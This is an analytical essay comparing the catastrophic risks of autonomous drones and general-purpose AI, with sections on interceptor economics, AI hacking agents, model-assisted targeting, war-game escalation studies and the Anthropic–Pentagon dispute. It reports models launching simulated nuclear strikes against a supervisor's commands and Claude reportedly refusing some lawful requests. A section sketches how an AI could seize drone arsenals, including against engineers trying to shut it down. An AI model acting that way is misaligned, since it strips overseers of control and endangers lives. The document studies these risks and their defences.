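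This calculation treats each interceptor's chance of success as independent of the others'. If the attacking drones are too fast for one Sting, they are probably too fast for all five. The defenders also need 500 interceptors in the right place. RUSI points out that the interceptors have a short range, so an attacker can fly around them. Ukraine can wear down a group of Gerans over hundreds of kilometres, but the Baltic states have much less territory.

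A $4 million missile may be worth firing at a $20,000 drone that is about to hit a power station or a hospital. The larger problem is that missiles run out. CBS News' *Why lasers, at $3 per shot, may be the next frontier* reported that America's Gulf allies were running low on interceptors within days. According to UA.News' *Ukraine intercepts 70% of jet-powered drones* (2026), President Zelensky said in November that Ukraine had a severe shortage of Patriot missiles, which it needs against ballistic missiles. RUSI considers cruise and ballistic missiles the main cause of heavy damage, so every Patriot missile fired at a Geran drone makes the next missile attack more dangerous.

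Lasers could avoid both problems, since a shot costs a few dollars and needs only electricity. But a LOCUST, AeroVironment's laser for the US military, costs roughly $8 million. Even if its crew and repairs cost nothing, it would have to stop about 3,500 drones before it became cheaper than using one $2,300 Sting per drone. Ross told reporters in August that he was sceptical of arguments based only on the cost per shot. The US Army is nevertheless buying more. In September it gave AeroVironment a $464.8 million contract, which the company calls the first US production contract for such weapons (Lawrence, 2026, *Army awards AeroVironment nearly $500M contract for laser weapons*).

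Interceptor drones are cheap now but may become more expensive as attack drones get faster. Militarnyi's *Interceptor Drones Already Shooting Down Jet-Powered Drones* argues that jet-powered attack drones are turning into cruise missiles, and that interceptors may turn into full missile systems to catch them. But an engineer on one Ukrainian programme told the Kyiv Independent that his team's faster prototypes were not significantly more expensive than its current interceptors.

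### Whether predictable weapons are easier to stop

In *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons* (2020), Aguirre describes a dilemma in building these weapons. A commander wants to know in advance what a weapon will attack and under what conditions. But once other machines are trying to defeat the weapon, the enemy can exploit any behaviour the commander can predict. Aguirre expects this to push armies towards fast, flexible weapons that react to one another in ways nobody can foresee or interrupt.

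The dilemma is strongest for the choice of target. No responsible commander would want a weapon to randomly change what it counts as a tank, so the enemy can study its rules and build decoys to match. The dilemma is weaker for movement, because a drone can choose its route at random while the commander still knows which target it will attack and when. Suppose there are ten routes to the target and the defenders have guns on three. They will eventually move a gun to any route the drone always takes, but if it chooses at random, the guns will cover its route only 30% of the time.

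Fixed behaviour helps defenders because every copy of a drone behaves the same way until the next update, so a decoy that fools one will probably fool the rest. In Ukraine, though, drones' physical limits, such as speed and range, seem to have helped defenders more. Interceptors could catch the Geran-2 because it was slow, and they became less effective when Russia built a faster aircraft. Neither result depended on how well anyone could predict a drone's decisions. Physical limits also apply to drones with unpredictable software.

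People can also change a weapon's behaviour quickly. Ross said that tactics and radio frequencies in Ukraine change every three to seven days, though new equipment takes longer. A countermeasure that takes five days to develop would be useful for only two days against a tactic that lasts seven.

Changing the aircraft takes months. Russia launched 180 jet drones in 2025 and 1,400 between January and mid-June 2026. Ukraine's Sting interceptor drones first shot down jet-powered Shaheds on 30 November 2025, according to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Interceptor Drone Downs Jet-Powered Shahed for the First Time*, but they could not do so reliably. Ukraine's first jet-powered interceptor entered service on 21 August 2026. Russia's slow start with jet drones gave Ukrainian engineers some warning, but the jets still got through more often than the older drones in November.

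### Agents that change method during an attack

When a defence stops a drone, people have to work out why and modify the next drone. An AI agent can change its method during an attack, as the agents that solved AISI's Zero Energy network did. Blocking a known method is therefore less useful against an agent than against fixed malware.

Defenders of computer networks have an advantage that air defences lack. An interceptor stops at most one drone, but repairing a software flaw stops every attack that depends on it, however many agents try. The same repair can protect a million other computers at almost no extra cost. Attackers can overwhelm a defence with numbers only if it has to deal with attacks one by one, as a security team reading alarms does.

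Where a flaw remains, repeated attempts favour the attacker. If each attempt independently had a 2% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. A long attempt with GLM-5.2 cost $46 in AISI's tests, so 100 attempts at that price would cost $4,600.

### Repair, restricted access and defensive AI

A fix protects only the computers that install it. In March 2017, Microsoft released a fix for the flaw that WannaCry later exploited. This was two months before the WannaCry outbreak and more than three months before NotPetya, but many organisations hadn't installed it. Some had good reasons to wait, because an update can break a hospital scanner or stop a production line. Publishing a fix also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw. The security company Mandiant estimated that the average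 time attackers took to exploit a flaw after the release of its fix fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to five days in 2023, before AI agents could do much of the work of exploiting flaws.

Restricting access limits the damage from unrepaired flaws. It also helps protect fully updated computers, which NotPetya could enter using passwords it found on other machines. An organisation can give each account only the permissions it needs, require a second proof of identity, separate important systems from the office network and keep backups offline. These measures don't depend on predicting an attacker's method. They also add steps for an agent to complete, each of which gives defenders another chance to notice it.

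Intrusions are hard to detect because they are rare, so most alarms may be false, as they can be for a drone searching the countryside. But if a company plants a fake password that no employee has any reason to use, almost any attempt to log in with it is a sign of an intruder. The password is a decoy, but an AI agent may be harder to fool than a drone's classifier because it can consider whether the password was too easy to find.

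AI can help with all of this work. In August 2025, DARPA finished a two-year contest for AI systems that find and repair flaws in widely used open-source software. The finalists' systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. The contest showed that automated repair can be cheap, but the organisers had designed the tasks to be solvable. A company also still has to check that a repair doesn't break anything.

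Defensive AI can also react faster than people. Some attackers using ARTEX gained privileged access in under three hours, so someone who reads an alarm the next morning may be too late to stop them. But a defensive agent that can disconnect computers by itself could do serious damage if it acted on false alarms, and an attacker might trigger false alarms deliberately.

### Whether attack or defence gains more

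In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argue that the advantage can shift between attackers and defenders as both improve. When both put more effort into finding flaws, attackers benefit at first and defenders later.

Better AI could make networks less safe for some years and then safer than they are now. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders each independently find any given flaw with probability *q*. On average, attackers will have found 100 × *q* × (1 − *q*) flaws that defenders have missed. As AI improves and *q* rises, this number grows from 9 at 10% to 25 at 50%, then falls to 9 at 90% and about 1 at 99%.

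The calculation assumes that defenders install every repair and that programmers add no new flaws. It also assumes that the sides search independently, but if they use similar models, they will tend to find the same flaws, and what matters most will be who finds them first. Open models trail the best closed ones by about four to seven months at hacking. If a software maker searches its code with a new closed model at once and its customers install repairs within a month, they could fix many flaws three to six months before someone with an open model found them. A customer that takes eight months to install repairs would lose that head start. The lag also doesn't help much against a state that has its own leading model or has stolen one.

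Published tests don't yet show whether attackers or defenders are ahead. Zero Energy tested attacks with no security team responding, and DARPA's contest tested repair with no attacker. A better test would give equally capable agents to attackers and defenders on the same network, include ordinary users whose work the defenders must not interrupt, and record the resources each side uses. Until then, the case that defenders have the advantage is strongest for large software companies that can repair their own products quickly, and weakest for hospitals, factories and water companies with old equipment that nobody repairs any more, where already known flaws may be enough for an attacking agent.

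## General-purpose models inside weapons and targeting

Armed forces can use a general-purpose model in an attack in three ways. It can propose targets or plans to people, who decide whether to strike. It can turn a commander's words into orders for a group of drones. It can also run on the weapon itself and interpret the camera's images. Armed forces already use models in the first way, while the best-known examples of the other two are a prize competition and a company's demonstration.

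### Models that propose targets

A decision-support system proposes targets or plans but formally leaves the decision to a person. The most discussed examples are Israel's Lavender and Gospel. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* that, according to six Israeli intelligence officers, Lavender scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to an armed group and at one point marked about 37,000 as suspected militants. Gospel proposed buildings as targets.

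The officers said that a check of several hundred names had found that Lavender was right about 90% of the time. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence.

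In both accounts, people approved the strikes. Prompt Media (2026), a Romanian outlet, therefore warns against confusing such systems with autonomous weapons. No one has shown that either system is a general-purpose model. As the officers describe it, Lavender resembles a munition's classifier, except that it labels people based on their data rather than vehicles based on their shape. Like a munition's classifier, it could learn the wrong cue. One source said that the training data for "Hamas operative" had included civil defence workers.

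General-purpose AI played a less direct part in Israeli targeting. The Associated Press reported in February 2025 that the army used commercial models from Microsoft and OpenAI to help transcribe and translate intercepted messages, which analysts then compared with the army's own targeting systems. An intelligence officer described a machine translation that confused "payment" with a word for part of a grenade launcher, an error that the people checking it did not notice at first.

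In the 2026 fighting in Iran, a general-purpose model reportedly came closer to choosing targets. The *Washington Post* reported in March that US forces were using Maven, a targeting system from the software company Palantir, with Anthropic's Claude built in. The newspaper's unnamed sources said the system had suggested hundreds of targets, ranked them by importance and supplied their coordinates. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the US campaign, confirmed that his forces used AI tools but said that people would always make the final decision. It is unclear from these accounts how much of the work Claude did, because Maven also contains older software that recognises objects in images.

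US forces said they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, about one every 86 seconds. If twenty teams had shared the work, each would have had almost half an hour per target, and planners had probably prepared many of the targets well in advance. So the pace alone doesn't prove that the checks were careless.

On the first day, a strike hit a girls' school in the town of Minab and, according to Iranian officials, killed more than 160 people. The *New York Times* reported that a preliminary US inquiry attributed the strike to outdated data, since the building had once belonged to a neighbouring military base. The early reports did not establish that an AI model contributed to the error. A model that ranks targets from an old database will repeat the database's errors faster than people would. But a model could also compare the database with recent images and flag a playground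 at a site listed as military.

A language model adds the risk that it will invent something plausible. When hackers used Claude, for example, it reported credentials that didn't work. An invented reason for a strike may look as convincing as a real one, and supervisors often miss errors even in simpler systems.

### Language models as leaders in simulated crises

An analyst can check a proposed target against a photograph, but can't check advice about whether to threaten another country in the same way. Researchers have instead studied how models behave in invented crises. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes a well-known early experiment. Eight copies of the same model each made decisions for a fictional country over 14 turns, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack.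 The researchers tested five models in scenarios that began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no conflict. All five models escalated in some form, often suddenly. They tended to start arms races and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons.

Those models are now obsolete, but the concern also applies to newer ones. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes an experiment by Xu and colleagues (2025) with 12 later models. Some launched simulated nuclear strikes contrary to a supervisor's commands, and better reasoning did not prevent this.

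In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in total. On each turn, both sides chose at the same time from 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. The table shows how often each model reached each level.

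| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Each model played only 14 sides, including both sides of the game against itself, so a single result changes these figures by about seven percentage points. GPT-5.2 never chose all-out war. Its two cases came from a rule that imitated accidents by occasionally replacing a player's choice with a more extreme one.

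GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games but in every game with a time limit, so a tester who tried only open-ended games would have thought it cautious. However, Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, and other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference. No model chose any of the eight concessions on offer, even when it was losing.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested models with single questions instead of games. Its 151 scenarios put real countries in the decision-maker's place, and eight models answered every version five times, producing 380,560 responses. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use between 8% and 23% of the time. None chose nuclear use in more than 2% of responses.

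Repetition explains some of the gap between that and the nuclear use in 95% of Payne's games, because a game offers many chances to use a weapon. His games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two sides made about 31 choices. If each choice independently had a 2% chance of being nuclear use, about 47% of games would include it (1 − 0.98³¹). Reaching 95% would take a rate of about 9% per choice. The rest of the gap probably comes from rivals that hit back, deadlines and Payne's games having winners.

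When a model is used as an adviser, the inconsistency Jensen and colleagues found may be more worrying than the average recommendation. All five runs gave the same answer to only 43% of the escalation prompts, and in 24% of cases a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. If a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five, an official who wants that advice has a 20% chance of getting it by asking once and an 89% chance of getting it at least once by asking ten times.

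Small changes to the situation also affect what the models recommend. They chose nuclear options 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Some of this difference may accurately reflect states' different nuclear policies, and a quarter of the responses for China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. A difference between languages is harder to defend, but Touchent found in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. The four models in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) also differed substantially in how readily they went to war.

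Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues tested people on the same choices. An earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues did compare models with national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis, and found that the models could be more aggressive. The newer experiments show that a model's advice can be unstable, but not that it is worse than a general's. A defence ministry would add its own instructions, documents and tools, which could make the results better or worse.

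### From a commander's words to drone orders

The Pentagon wants to use AI for more than advice. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) quotes its plan to develop AI agents for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. Days later, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced a $100 million prize for software that lets people direct autonomous vehicles in plain language instead of through menus. The paper argues that language models are an obvious way to do this, and maybe the only one, though the prize isn't evidence that they would work.

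Bloomberg reported in February 2026 that OpenAI was involved in an entry, but that its model would only translate spoken commands into digital instructions and would not control the drones or choose targets. Scout AI, an American start-up, has demonstrated a model in a much larger role. *Wired* reported that month that a model with more than 100 billion weights had received a written order to destroy a truck. It passed instructions to smaller models on a ground vehicle and two drones, which found the truck and blew it up. The company chose the site and the target, so the demonstration is little evidence of how the system would cope with jamming, decoys or civilians.

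Drones can coordinate with one another without a language model. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that Ukrainian forces had used software from the company Swarmer in more than 100 operations, usually with three drones. A language model is added to interpret orders, which creates a new way for the system to fail. If a commander says "stop anything crossing the bridge", the model has to determine whether "stop" means block or destroy and whether "anything" includes a family on foot, choices the commander would have to make if the orders were given through a menu.

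When a single model directs 20 drones, a misunderstood order affects all of them at once. If 20 human pilots heard the same strange order, one of them might question it. If the model misreads 1% of orders and a brigade issues 200 a day, it will misread two a day on average.

Engineers can contain much of this risk. They can make the model fill in a fixed form with the area, type of target, time and number of drones, then show it to the commander for approval. Ordinary software can reject any order outside the limits the commander set. The software won't catch an order that is wrong but within those limits, and a commander in a hurry may approve the form without reading it.

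### A model on the weapon itself

The small models in Scout AI's vehicles had about 10 billion weights. At four bits per weight, such a model needs 5 gigabytes of memory, which a computer small enough for a drone can provide. The computer has to read all the weights to generate each token, so if it reads 100 gigabytes a second, it could generate about 20 tokens a second. A short description of a scene would take at least a second, during which a drone flying at 100 km/h would travel at least 28 m and a conventional detector could process dozens of images. Designers will therefore probably keep small, fast programs for tracking and steering, and use the general model only to identify the target.

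The best argument for using a general-purpose model in targeting is that it is not restricted to a short list of labels. It might detect that a soldier has raised his hands or that an ambulance has stopped beside the truck, which a classifier trained only on vehicles cannot do.

A model with broader abilities can also be fooled in more ways. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Goh, Cammarata and colleagues put a handwritten "iPod" label on an apple, and a model trained on images and text identified the apple as an iPod. A classifier that could not read would have ignored the label. An enemy could try writing a false label on a vehicle, or even an instruction to the drone. Newer models may resist such a simple trick, but developers would have to test them against far more kinds of trick than they do a detector.

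Unlike a fixed classifier, a general-purpose model on board a weapon could in principle deceive its operators or resist a recall. But models small enough to run on a drone are much less capable than the agents that broke into Hugging Face, so for now the more realistic danger is that they misread the scene.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic and the Pentagon disagree about who should decide when a general model is ready for use in weapons and targeting. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* describes a court filing in which Anthropic says the Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 and requested permission in September for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 4 March 2026, the Pentagon designated the company a supply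 chain risk under two laws.

In August, a federal judge in California struck down one of the two designations, but on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The appeals court's ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work, but does not ban Claude from the rest of the government (Associated Press, *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

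The results differ partly because the cases involve different laws. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), a commentary favourable to the Pentagon, notes that the law in the California case concentrates on hostile or malicious conduct, while the law in the other case is broader. The appeals court accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but thought the Pentagon could still reasonably fear that the company would design Claude to refuse tasks the contract allowed.

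On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed similar pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

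Anthropic and the Pentagon both worry about reliability, but about opposite errors. Anthropic argues that current models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person. The Pentagon worries that Claude will refuse a lawful order, and PJ Media reports that Claude has already refused some requests involving threat assessments and intercepted messages about violence. Tests could measure how often each error occurs, but the appeals court did not need to decide whether Claude could choose targets safely.

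Anthropic's restriction covered weapons that attack without a person's decision, but not software that proposes targets, which is the role Claude reportedly had in Iran. The practical difference may be small if a person approves a proposed target after 20 seconds. Contract terms like these matter more because AI laws often exempt military uses. But one company's refusal cannot keep general-purpose models out of weapons, since the Pentagon can buy from a competitor or use an open model.

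### Seizing an existing arsenal

Turchin argues that a large stock of autonomous weapons would reduce the intelligence needed for mass killing. States that built the drones would already have solved the hard problems of flying, recognising people and delivering explosives, so an intruder would only have to change the targets. He illustrates this with a program of a few lines that tells a machine to find a human, kill the human and repeat.

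A terrorist or an AI could break into a weapons system. Turchin thinks an AI short of superintelligence might not have time to invent its own weapons, so it would take over existing ones. It would use its intelligence to break into them, and general-purpose agents have improved quickly at that.

One reply is that real arsenals are fragmented. Ukraine's drones come from many makers, so an intruder who broke into one system would control only part of the stock. Most small drones also have a short range. Turchin himself notes that the cheapest could fly only 1–2 km, and thinks drones would need a range of more than 1,000 km, perhaps with the help of larger carriers, to pose a global risk. Finally, people have to charge the batteries, attach the warheads and put the drones in position, which an intruder could not do by hacking.

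The number of wrong strikes an intruder could carry out with a seized arsenal is limited by the number of weapons ready to fire, not the number in storage. Suppose an army owns 100,000 drones, but only 2% are armed and ready to launch on a given day, and 30% of those run the software that the intruder has broken into. The intruder could launch 600 drones, which could be a terrible attack on a nearby city, but soldiers would then stop preparing more.

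These protections could weaken as armies modernise. Auterion's two orders for Ukraine cover 83,000 guidance modules and guided drones, so a malicious update from one supplier might reach many weapons if they accept updates remotely. Containers that store, charge and launch drones automatically would reduce the need for soldiers. A language model with authority over many types of drone would also undo much of the fragmentation, because an intruder who controlled it would not have to break into each type separately.

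Access to weapons could affect whether people manage to stop an AI, for instance if it used them against the engineers trying to shut it down. That is one answer to a sceptic who says that an AI too powerful to stop could obtain weapons anyway, and that people would eventually defeat a weaker one. Even an armed AI would need electricity and working computers, which for now depend on people.

Armies can keep the risk low by using separate codes for each unit, refusing remote updates in the field and requiring a soldier to arm each warhead by hand. Arming by hand would work even against an AI that had learned to forge orders, but it would slow down a launch, a serious disadvantage for an army that wants to send hundreds of drones at once.

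## How much harm each could do, and how threat assessments rank them

Six hundred armed drones can kill only the people they reach, whoever gives the orders. Their worst case therefore depends mainly on how many drones someone could afford and what share of them would kill. General-purpose AI has no stock of weapons to count, so people estimate its worst case in other ways. Most official assessments cover only one of the two categories or combine them, so they rarely compare the two directly.

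### The cost of a mass drone attack

Aguirre estimated the cost of killing people with drones like those in *Slaughterbots*, each made from a tiny aircraft, a bullet and smartphone parts. He thinks factories could soon make them for $100 each. He doubles that to pay for delivery and assumes that half the drones kill someone, which gives $400 a death. Killing 100,000 people would cost $40 million and take 200,000 drones, which he thinks could plausibly fit in one 40-foot shipping container.

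It is easy to repeat the calculation with other figures:

cost per death = 2 × price ÷ share of drones that kill someone

| Price of a drone | Share that kill someone | Cost per death | Drones for 100,000 deaths | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 (Aguirre) | 50% | $400 | 200,000 | $40 million |
| $500 | 50% | $2,000 | 200,000 | $200 million |
| $500 | 10% | $10,000 | 1 million | $1 billion |
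| $500 | 1% | $100,000 | 10 million | $10 billion |

The $500 price is closer to what FPV drones cost today. A 1% success rate is plausible against a prepared defence, for example if defenders stop 90% of the drones and one in ten of the rest kills someone. It is probably too low for a surprise attack on an undefended city, where one drone might also kill several people in a crowd. The cost per death could therefore range from hundreds of dollars to $100,000, depending mostly on the victims' defences.

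An attacker would also find it much harder to hide 10 million FPV drones than 13,000. If each drone and its warhead take up five litres, about 13,000 fit in a 40-foot container, and 10 million would fill about 750 containers.

Aguirre compares his drone scenario with a nuclear strike. He cites an estimate that a 100-kiloton weapon would kill about 200,000 people in San Francisco. He says nuclear weapons cost billions of dollars to develop, and then tens to hundreds of millions per warhead. Maas, Matteucci and Cooke, in a chapter on military AI and global catastrophe, give lower prices for existing weapons. An American Minuteman III missile with three warheads costs about $48.5 million. If each warhead killed 100,000 people, that would be about $160 per death, less than half of Aguirre's figure for drones.

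They conclude that drone swarms look somewhat, but not dramatically, less cost-effective than most existing weapons of mass destruction. This holds for Aguirre's prices, but at $100,000 a death, drones would cost about 600 times as much as the missile. The comparison matters only to a government that can choose between the two weapons. A group that cannot get enriched uranium can still buy the motors and batteries needed for drones.

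### What it would take to kill everyone

Turchin asked how many drones human extinction would require. He assumed a population of 10 billion, one drone per person, no defences and no delivery costs. At $30 each, the price of a small camera drone in 2018, the drones would cost $300 billion. He thought a superpower might spend at most $100 billion on such a weapon, so the price would have to fall to $10 each.

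Turchin expected mass production to lower the price of a drone from just under $10 in bulk to about $1.30. He used a rule of thumb that making a thousand times as many of something cuts the cost of each to about a seventh, or by roughly 18% for every doubling of output. He thought industry might be able to make tens of billions of small military drones in the 2020s.

The same rule gives a less alarming result with current figures. Ukraine can make an estimated 8 million FPV drones a year. A thousandfold increase would yield 8 billion, about one for each person alive, and cut the price of each from $400 to about $57. Together they would cost over $450 billion, excluding delivery. A smaller drone designed only to kill people would be cheaper, but nobody is known to make one in such numbers.

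Cheap drones are only one of Turchin's conditions, all of which would have to hold.

| Turchin's condition | Situation in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Drones cost less than $10, perhaps less than $1 | Not met: FPV drones cost a few hundred dollars |
| Drones can travel more than 1,000 km, perhaps on larger carriers | Met only by large drones such as the Shahed, which cost at least $20,000 |
| Drones can get past defences | Partly met: Ukraine stops most of them, but few other places have such defences |
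| Conflict leads states to build swarms that could kill whole populations | Partly met: states at war make millions of drones, but apparently not for this purpose |
| Superintelligence arrives at least several years after AI as good as a self-driving car's fits on a small drone | Undecided: small drones can recognise targets, and general-purpose AI is improving quickly |

He put the chance of extinction from drone swarms alone at about 1%, without giving a calculation or a time period. An independent 40% chance for each of the five conditions would produce about that figure (0.4⁵ ≈ 0.01). If the price condition had only a 5% chance, the total would fall to about 0.1%. But the conditions are not independent, because a world war would increase production, lower prices and make governments more willing to attack civilians.

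Turchin thought drones were much more likely to contribute to a catastrophe than to cause one alone. In a world war, nuclear weapons would destroy cities and bunkers, engineered diseases would reach remote places, and drones could hunt people who were dispersed or lightly protected. He also pointed out that biological weapons might kill everyone for thousands of times less money than drones would. If so, someone who wanted to cause extinction would have little reason to choose drones.

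### The dispute over *Slaughterbots*

An attack could fall far short of extinction and still be among the deadliest in history. Scharre doubted that even this was likely. In *Why You Shouldn't Fear "Slaughterbots"* (2017), he argued that the film depended on four assumptions:

- Governments would mass-produce tiny lethal drones as weapons of mass destruction.
- Nobody would have an effective defence.
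- Governments would be unable to keep military weapons away from terrorists.
- Terrorists would be able to launch large, coordinated attacks.

He considered these questionable at best. He accepted that terrorists could use drones, but not on the scale in the film.

Russell, Aguirre and two colleagues replied in 2018. As Turchin summarises it, they argued that states may have reasons to build large drone forces, that defence is difficult, and that terrorists could obtain many drones and coordinate an attack. They also expected larger drones to carry small ones and release them in the last moments of an attack, which would make the small drones' short range less of an obstacle.

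Events since then have supported parts of both arguments. Governments have mass-produced small lethal drones, but mainly to attack soldiers and vehicles. Defences against them exist but are expensive and incomplete. Armed groups did not need to steal military drones, because they could arm commercial ones. Scharre has been right about scale so far, since no terrorist group is known to have attacked with thousands of drones at once. That could change faster than he expected, because factories now make these drones by the million.

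### Whether swarms are weapons of mass destruction

Zachary Kallenborn, an American researcher on drones and terrorism, argued in *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?* (2020) that armed swarms operating without human control are weapons of mass destruction. He said they could do enough harm to qualify and could not reliably tell civilians from soldiers. Maas and colleagues quote him as saying that swarms are unlikely to match most major nuclear weapons but could do as much harm as the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Those bombs killed at least 140,000 and 74,000 people respectively.

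Aguirre instead counts a weapon as one of mass destruction if a single person can use it to kill many people without an army or much other support. An autonomous swarm qualifies if one person can launch it, but rifles and tanks don't, because killing more people with them takes more soldiers.

But the drones also have to be prepared for launch. If one person can prepare 50 a day, preparing 200,000 would take 100 people 40 days. Any of those people might reveal the plan or refuse to take part, so today's drones only partly meet Aguirre's test.

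Aguirre thinks governments might be more willing to use swarms than nuclear weapons. Drones would leave buildings standing and land habitable, so they would be more useful for seizing territory. They could also select victims by uniform, face or apparent ethnic group. A careful government could use this to spare civilians, but Aguirre worries that it would also make mass killing easier to justify. Even inaccurate selection could be dangerous, because a government that wanted to kill an ethnic minority might not care if 20% of the victims belonged to some other group.

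### Barriers to a global catastrophe

Maas and colleagues define a global catastrophe as an event or connected series of events that kills at least a million people in several regions of the world within a few years. They judge that drone swarms are unlikely to cause one soon, mainly because of cost, production and delivery.

Their evidence on production is now out of date. They cite a 2019 forecast that the world would buy about 2,000 attack drones over the following decade, and sales of about 5 million consumer drones in 2020. Ukraine alone made about 2 million drones in 2024. The 2019 forecast probably left out small FPV drones, which are the ones that matter for this argument.

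So production is a weaker barrier than it seemed. If 10% of drones killed someone, a million deaths would take 10 million drones, which Ukraine could build in about 15 months at its estimated capacity. An attacker would still have to stockpile the drones instead of using them at the front, deliver them to several regions, and launch them before people took cover. The success rate would probably fall after the first attacks.

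Maas and colleagues also consider how fewer drones could do more harm, by spreading a chemical or biological agent or attacking a nuclear power station. The number of deaths from a chemical or biological attack would depend mostly on the agent. An attack on a power station would not necessarily require autonomy, because piloted drones or missiles could hit the same target. Maas and colleagues regard mass repression and genocide inside a country as another risk that researchers have hardly explored. A government doing this would control the territory, so it would be much easier to get weapons to their targets and past any defences.

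### How AI could make nuclear war more likely

Autonomous weapons might do the most harm by helping to start a nuclear war. Aguirre cites estimates that a large nuclear war would kill 1–7 billion people in its first year and has a 0.5% to 20% chance of happening over the next few decades. If autonomous weapons raised that chance by a tenth, from 0.5% to 0.55% or from 20% to 22%, they would add between 500,000 and about 150 million expected deaths.

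He compares this with the number of soldiers the weapons might save, which he puts at tens of thousands at most. If they saved 50,000 soldiers and a nuclear war would kill a billion people, a rise of 0.005 percentage points in the chance of nuclear war would cancel the benefit (50,000 ÷ 1 billion). The war in Ukraine has killed far more than 50,000 soldiers, but even if autonomous weapons saved 500,000, a rise of 0.05 points would cancel the benefit.

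If cheap drones helped a country defend itself without threatening to use nuclear weapons, they might lower the chance of nuclear war by the same tiny amount and save as many lives in expectation. Aguirre's conclusion therefore depends on whether autonomous weapons raise or lower that chance, and nobody can measure changes that small. He expects a rise because he thinks states will find it easier to use force and machines may react to one another too quickly for people to intervene. Both reasons are plausible, but neither provides an estimate of how large the rise would be.

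Maas and colleagues think the combination of military AI and nuclear weapons is much more likely to cause a global catastrophe than drone swarms are. They describe six routes to such a catastrophe. They don't sort the routes by type of AI, but some fit one type better than the other.

| Route to nuclear escalation | Example | Type of AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI takes part in launch decisions | Software authorises a launch or chooses targets | Either |
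| Leaders have less time | A government rushes because it thinks the enemy's AI is faster | Either |
| AI runs supporting systems | A fault cuts the electricity to a command centre | Either |
| False information | A convincing fake suggests that an attack has begun | Mainly general-purpose |
| Cyberattack on nuclear command | An intruder disables a warning system | Mainly general-purpose |
| Threats to nuclear forces | Naval drones track submarines that carry missiles | Mainly purpose-built |

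Few governments seem interested in letting software launch nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union came closest with a system called Perimeter. Once officials switched it on in a crisis, it could launch the country's missiles if its sensors detected a nuclear attack and it lost contact with the Kremlin, though a few human operators were still involved.

The other routes don't require anyone to hand over the launch decision. A state that believed an enemy's drones could find all its submarines might fire first in a crisis, even if the drones did not work well. A third party could also start a war between two nuclear powers by attacking one's warning system and making the other look responsible.

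An attack in June 2025 was a limited test of what happens when drones attack nuclear forces. Ukraine hid 117 small drones in trucks, drove them close to Russian airbases and attacked bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. US officials told Reuters that the drones hit up to 20 aircraft and destroyed about 10. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, but it still had its missiles and submarines, so the attack did not threaten its ability to retaliate. A swarm that could also disable those would be far more dangerous.

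### Whether general-purpose AI has a ceiling

People who rank general-purpose AI as the greater danger often argue that the harm it could do has no fixed limit. A drone's warhead limits the damage it can do, whereas a sufficiently capable AI could help to make a pathogen, attack power grids or deceive a government, and could try another method if one failed.

This is a strong argument for studying general-purpose AI, but not enough to rank it first, because an unknown limit doesn't mean the harm will be large. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a drone attack that kills a million people, or 10,000 expected deaths. If AI had a 0.001% chance of killing all 8 billion people, the expected deaths would be 80,000, but at 0.00001% they would be 800. The ranking depends on which of these two tiny probabilities is right, and that can't be determined from past events.

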